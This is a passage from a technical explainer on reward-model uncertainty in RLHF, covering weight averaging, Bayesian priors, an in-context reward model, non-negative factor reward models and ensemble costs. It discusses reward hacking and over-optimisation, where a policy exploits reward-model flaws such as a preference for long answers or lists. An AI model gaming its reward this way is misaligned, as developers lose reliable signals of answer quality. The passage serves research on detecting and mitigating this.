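Averaging the models' weights preserves what the models have all learned, which can include a preference for long answers as well as real signs of quality. The models must also share a pretrained network, so this method can't use the different pretraining seeds that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

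### Priors and posteriors

Bayesian methods can measure uncertainty with a single model. They start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which weights or scores are plausible before training, and update it with the labels to get the posterior. The prior acts as an explicit regulariser, and the spread of the posterior measures uncertainty.

For example, a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a weight w adds w²/2 to the loss. If w alone determines the score gap in n comparisons, and every label agrees, the quantity to minimise is

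n · log(1 + e^−w) + w²/2.

With one comparison, this is the squared gap penalty with λ = 1, so the best gap is again 0.40. The best gap rises to 3.4 with 100 comparisons and 7.2 with 10,000. A prior on the weights counts once for the whole dataset, so its influence fades as labels accumulate. That fading is appropriate if the comparisons are independent evidence, but the prior offers little protection if 10,000 labels reflect the same bias.

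The posterior also changes the predictions. If the posterior gives the gap a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, averaging over the possible gaps lowers the prediction from 98.2% to about 87%. With a linear head, the variance of one answer's score is

hᵀ C h,

where h is the answer's hidden state and C is the posterior covariance of the head's weights. It is large if h points in a direction that few training answers covered. A method called AdvPO uses the last hidden states in a similar way. As Ono and colleagues describe it, AdvPO builds a matrix from the reward model's training data, uses it to work out which reward functions are plausible, and trains the policy on a pessimistic one.

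Eisenstein and colleagues make the more basic objection that such calculations account for having too few comparisons but treat the pretrained features as given. If a flawed answer has a hidden state just like a good answer's, its estimated uncertainty will be low.

### An in-context reward model

Hong, Tang and Wang place the prior on each preference instead of on the weights. Their reward model receives N example comparisons along with the prompt and answer, so developers can change what it favours without retraining it. For each answer it returns a utility u and a confidence s. For a pair, these give

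μ = σ(u_w − u_l) and τ = softplus(s_w) + softplus(s_l) + 1,

where softplus(s) = log(1 + e^s) keeps the result positive. Together, μ and τ define a Beta distribution over z, the unknown probability that people prefer y_w. The mean of this distribution is μ, and a larger τ makes it narrower. The loss is

L = −E[log z] + (λ/N) · KL(Beta distribution, prior),

where E is the average over the Beta distribution and the prior is uniform, so every preference probability is equally plausible at first. The first term rewards certainty that people prefer y_w. The KL term grows without limit as the prediction approaches certainty, which rules out an infinite gap.

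From their theorem, the loss on a single labelled pair is lowest when the difference in utility is

Δ = log(1 + N/λ).

With λ = 0.1, the value used in most of the experiments, the best gap is 2.4 for one example and 5.1 for 16, which correspond to predictions of 92% and 99.4%. In effect, the prior adds one imaginary vote for each answer, and the label counts as N/λ real votes, or 160 when N = 16. So the model can still be very confident after a single judgement.

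The theorem assumes that μ and τ can take any value for each pair, although a network computes them from shared weights. The method also assumes that all the example comparisons follow a single standard, and that more examples justify more confidence about the new pair.

Another weakness is that the loss trains the confidence output to reflect the number of examples, but not how ambiguous or unfamiliar an answer is. By the same theorem, the best value of τ is 2 + N/λ for every pair. It stays the same if people split 60–40 over a pair, because votes for and against add equally to τ.

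To test the KL term, the researchers reversed the labels on some of the examples and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on new pairs. They considered it ideal for a model to follow the reversed preference on 30% of new pairs when 30% of the examples were reversed. With 32 examples, the average difference from this target was 0.26 for a pairwise model trained with examples, 0.25 for their model without the KL term and 0.10 with it. The KL term therefore made the model easier to steer, but the test doesn't measure overconfidence because it counts the model's choices rather than its predicted probabilities.

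Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A published pairwise model scored 70.2% with no examples, so the approach's main advantage is that it can be adjusted.

The researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with several kinds of reward. It solved 53.8% of a 500-problem test when the in-context model supplied the reward, 51.4% (12 fewer problems) with an 8-billion-parameter pairwise model, and 50.4% with a program that checked the answers. With the stronger penalty λ = 0.5, the in-context model's result fell to 50.2%.

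For this training, the reward was softplus(s) · u, which the researchers call a heuristic. Its flaw is that the ranking of answers can depend on the zero point of u, which the loss doesn't fix. Suppose one answer has a utility u of 1.0 and a confidence factor softplus(s) of 2, and another has a utility of 1.2 and a factor of 1. The first gets the higher reward, 2.0 against 1.2. Subtracting 2 from both utilities leaves the loss unchanged, but the rewards become −2.0 and −0.8, so the second answer now gets the higher reward.

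### A reward model with non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use priors to make the reward model rely on fewer features. They write the score as

r = θ_1 · Φ_1 + θ_2 · Φ_2 + … + θ_K · Φ_K,

where θ_j is the strength of factor j in an answer and Φ_j is the importance of that factor for all answers. None of these numbers can be negative. Gamma priors, which can put most of their probability near zero, encourage the model to use only a few factors for each answer and to give most factors little importance.

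The network estimates a distribution for every θ_j from the answer's last hidden state, and training also learns a distribution for every Φ_j. The objective is to maximise

E[log σ(Δ)] − η · KL(θ) − η · KL(Φ),

where the first two terms add up over the training pairs and the third counts only once for the whole dataset. The KL terms measure how far the learned distributions are from their priors, and η sets their weight. For large values of θ_j, the penalty rises roughly in proportion to θ_j, while the pairwise loss can't fall below zero. Widening a gap this way eventually costs more than it gains. The influence of the penalty on Φ, however, fades as the dataset grows, like that of the prior on w above, so a large dataset could still support very wide gaps.

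The method assumes that quality is a sum of positive contributions, so a factual error can't subtract points directly and can only lower the value of some good factor. It also assumes that the factors that survive the pressure towards sparsity are the meaningful ones, but a preference for length could survive too, as it could in InfoRM.

Duan and colleagues report that their model substantially reduced over-optimisation, generalised better to unfamiliar data and produced scores that were easier to interpret than those of strong baselines. These results alone don't show that the remaining factors correspond to real qualities.

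### Costs and shared errors

The table compares the cost of each method, taking five models as the standard size of an ensemble.

| Method | Training | Scoring one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 5 fine-tuning runs | 5 networks |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 5 pretraining and 5 fine-tuning runs | 5 networks |
| Several heads on one network | 1 fine-tuning run | 1 network |
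| Weight averaging | 5 fine-tuning runs | 1 network |
| In-context model | 1 fine-tuning run with long inputs | 1 network with a long input |
| Non-negative factors | 1 fine-tuning run | 1 network |

A developer with enough compute to run five reward models could instead run one larger model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between five 770-million-parameter models, which have 3.9 billion parameters in total, and a single 3-billion-parameter model. In best-of-64 summarisation, the five models, which had different pretraining seeds, had a win rate of 85.0%, against 85.3% for the single model. In reinforcement learning with β = 0.01, the five smaller models did better, scoring 2.04 against 1.73. Ensembles therefore seem most worthwhile when the policy will move far from its starting point.

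None of these methods helps much if every model is confidently wrong. If three models score the flawed answer at 5.8, 6.0 and 6.2, the variance rule still gives it about 6. Averaging the weights would probably also preserve the error, and a Bayesian model can have a narrow posterior around a wrong score if the labels or the pretrained features support that score.

Developers can look for such errors by comparing the policy's answers with the preferred answers in the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues needed only simple counts of length, lists, copied text and numbers to find the habits their ensembles had missed. If the share of answers with lists rises from 8% to 50%, developers can ask people to compare answers with and without lists, and add those comparisons to the training data of every reward model.
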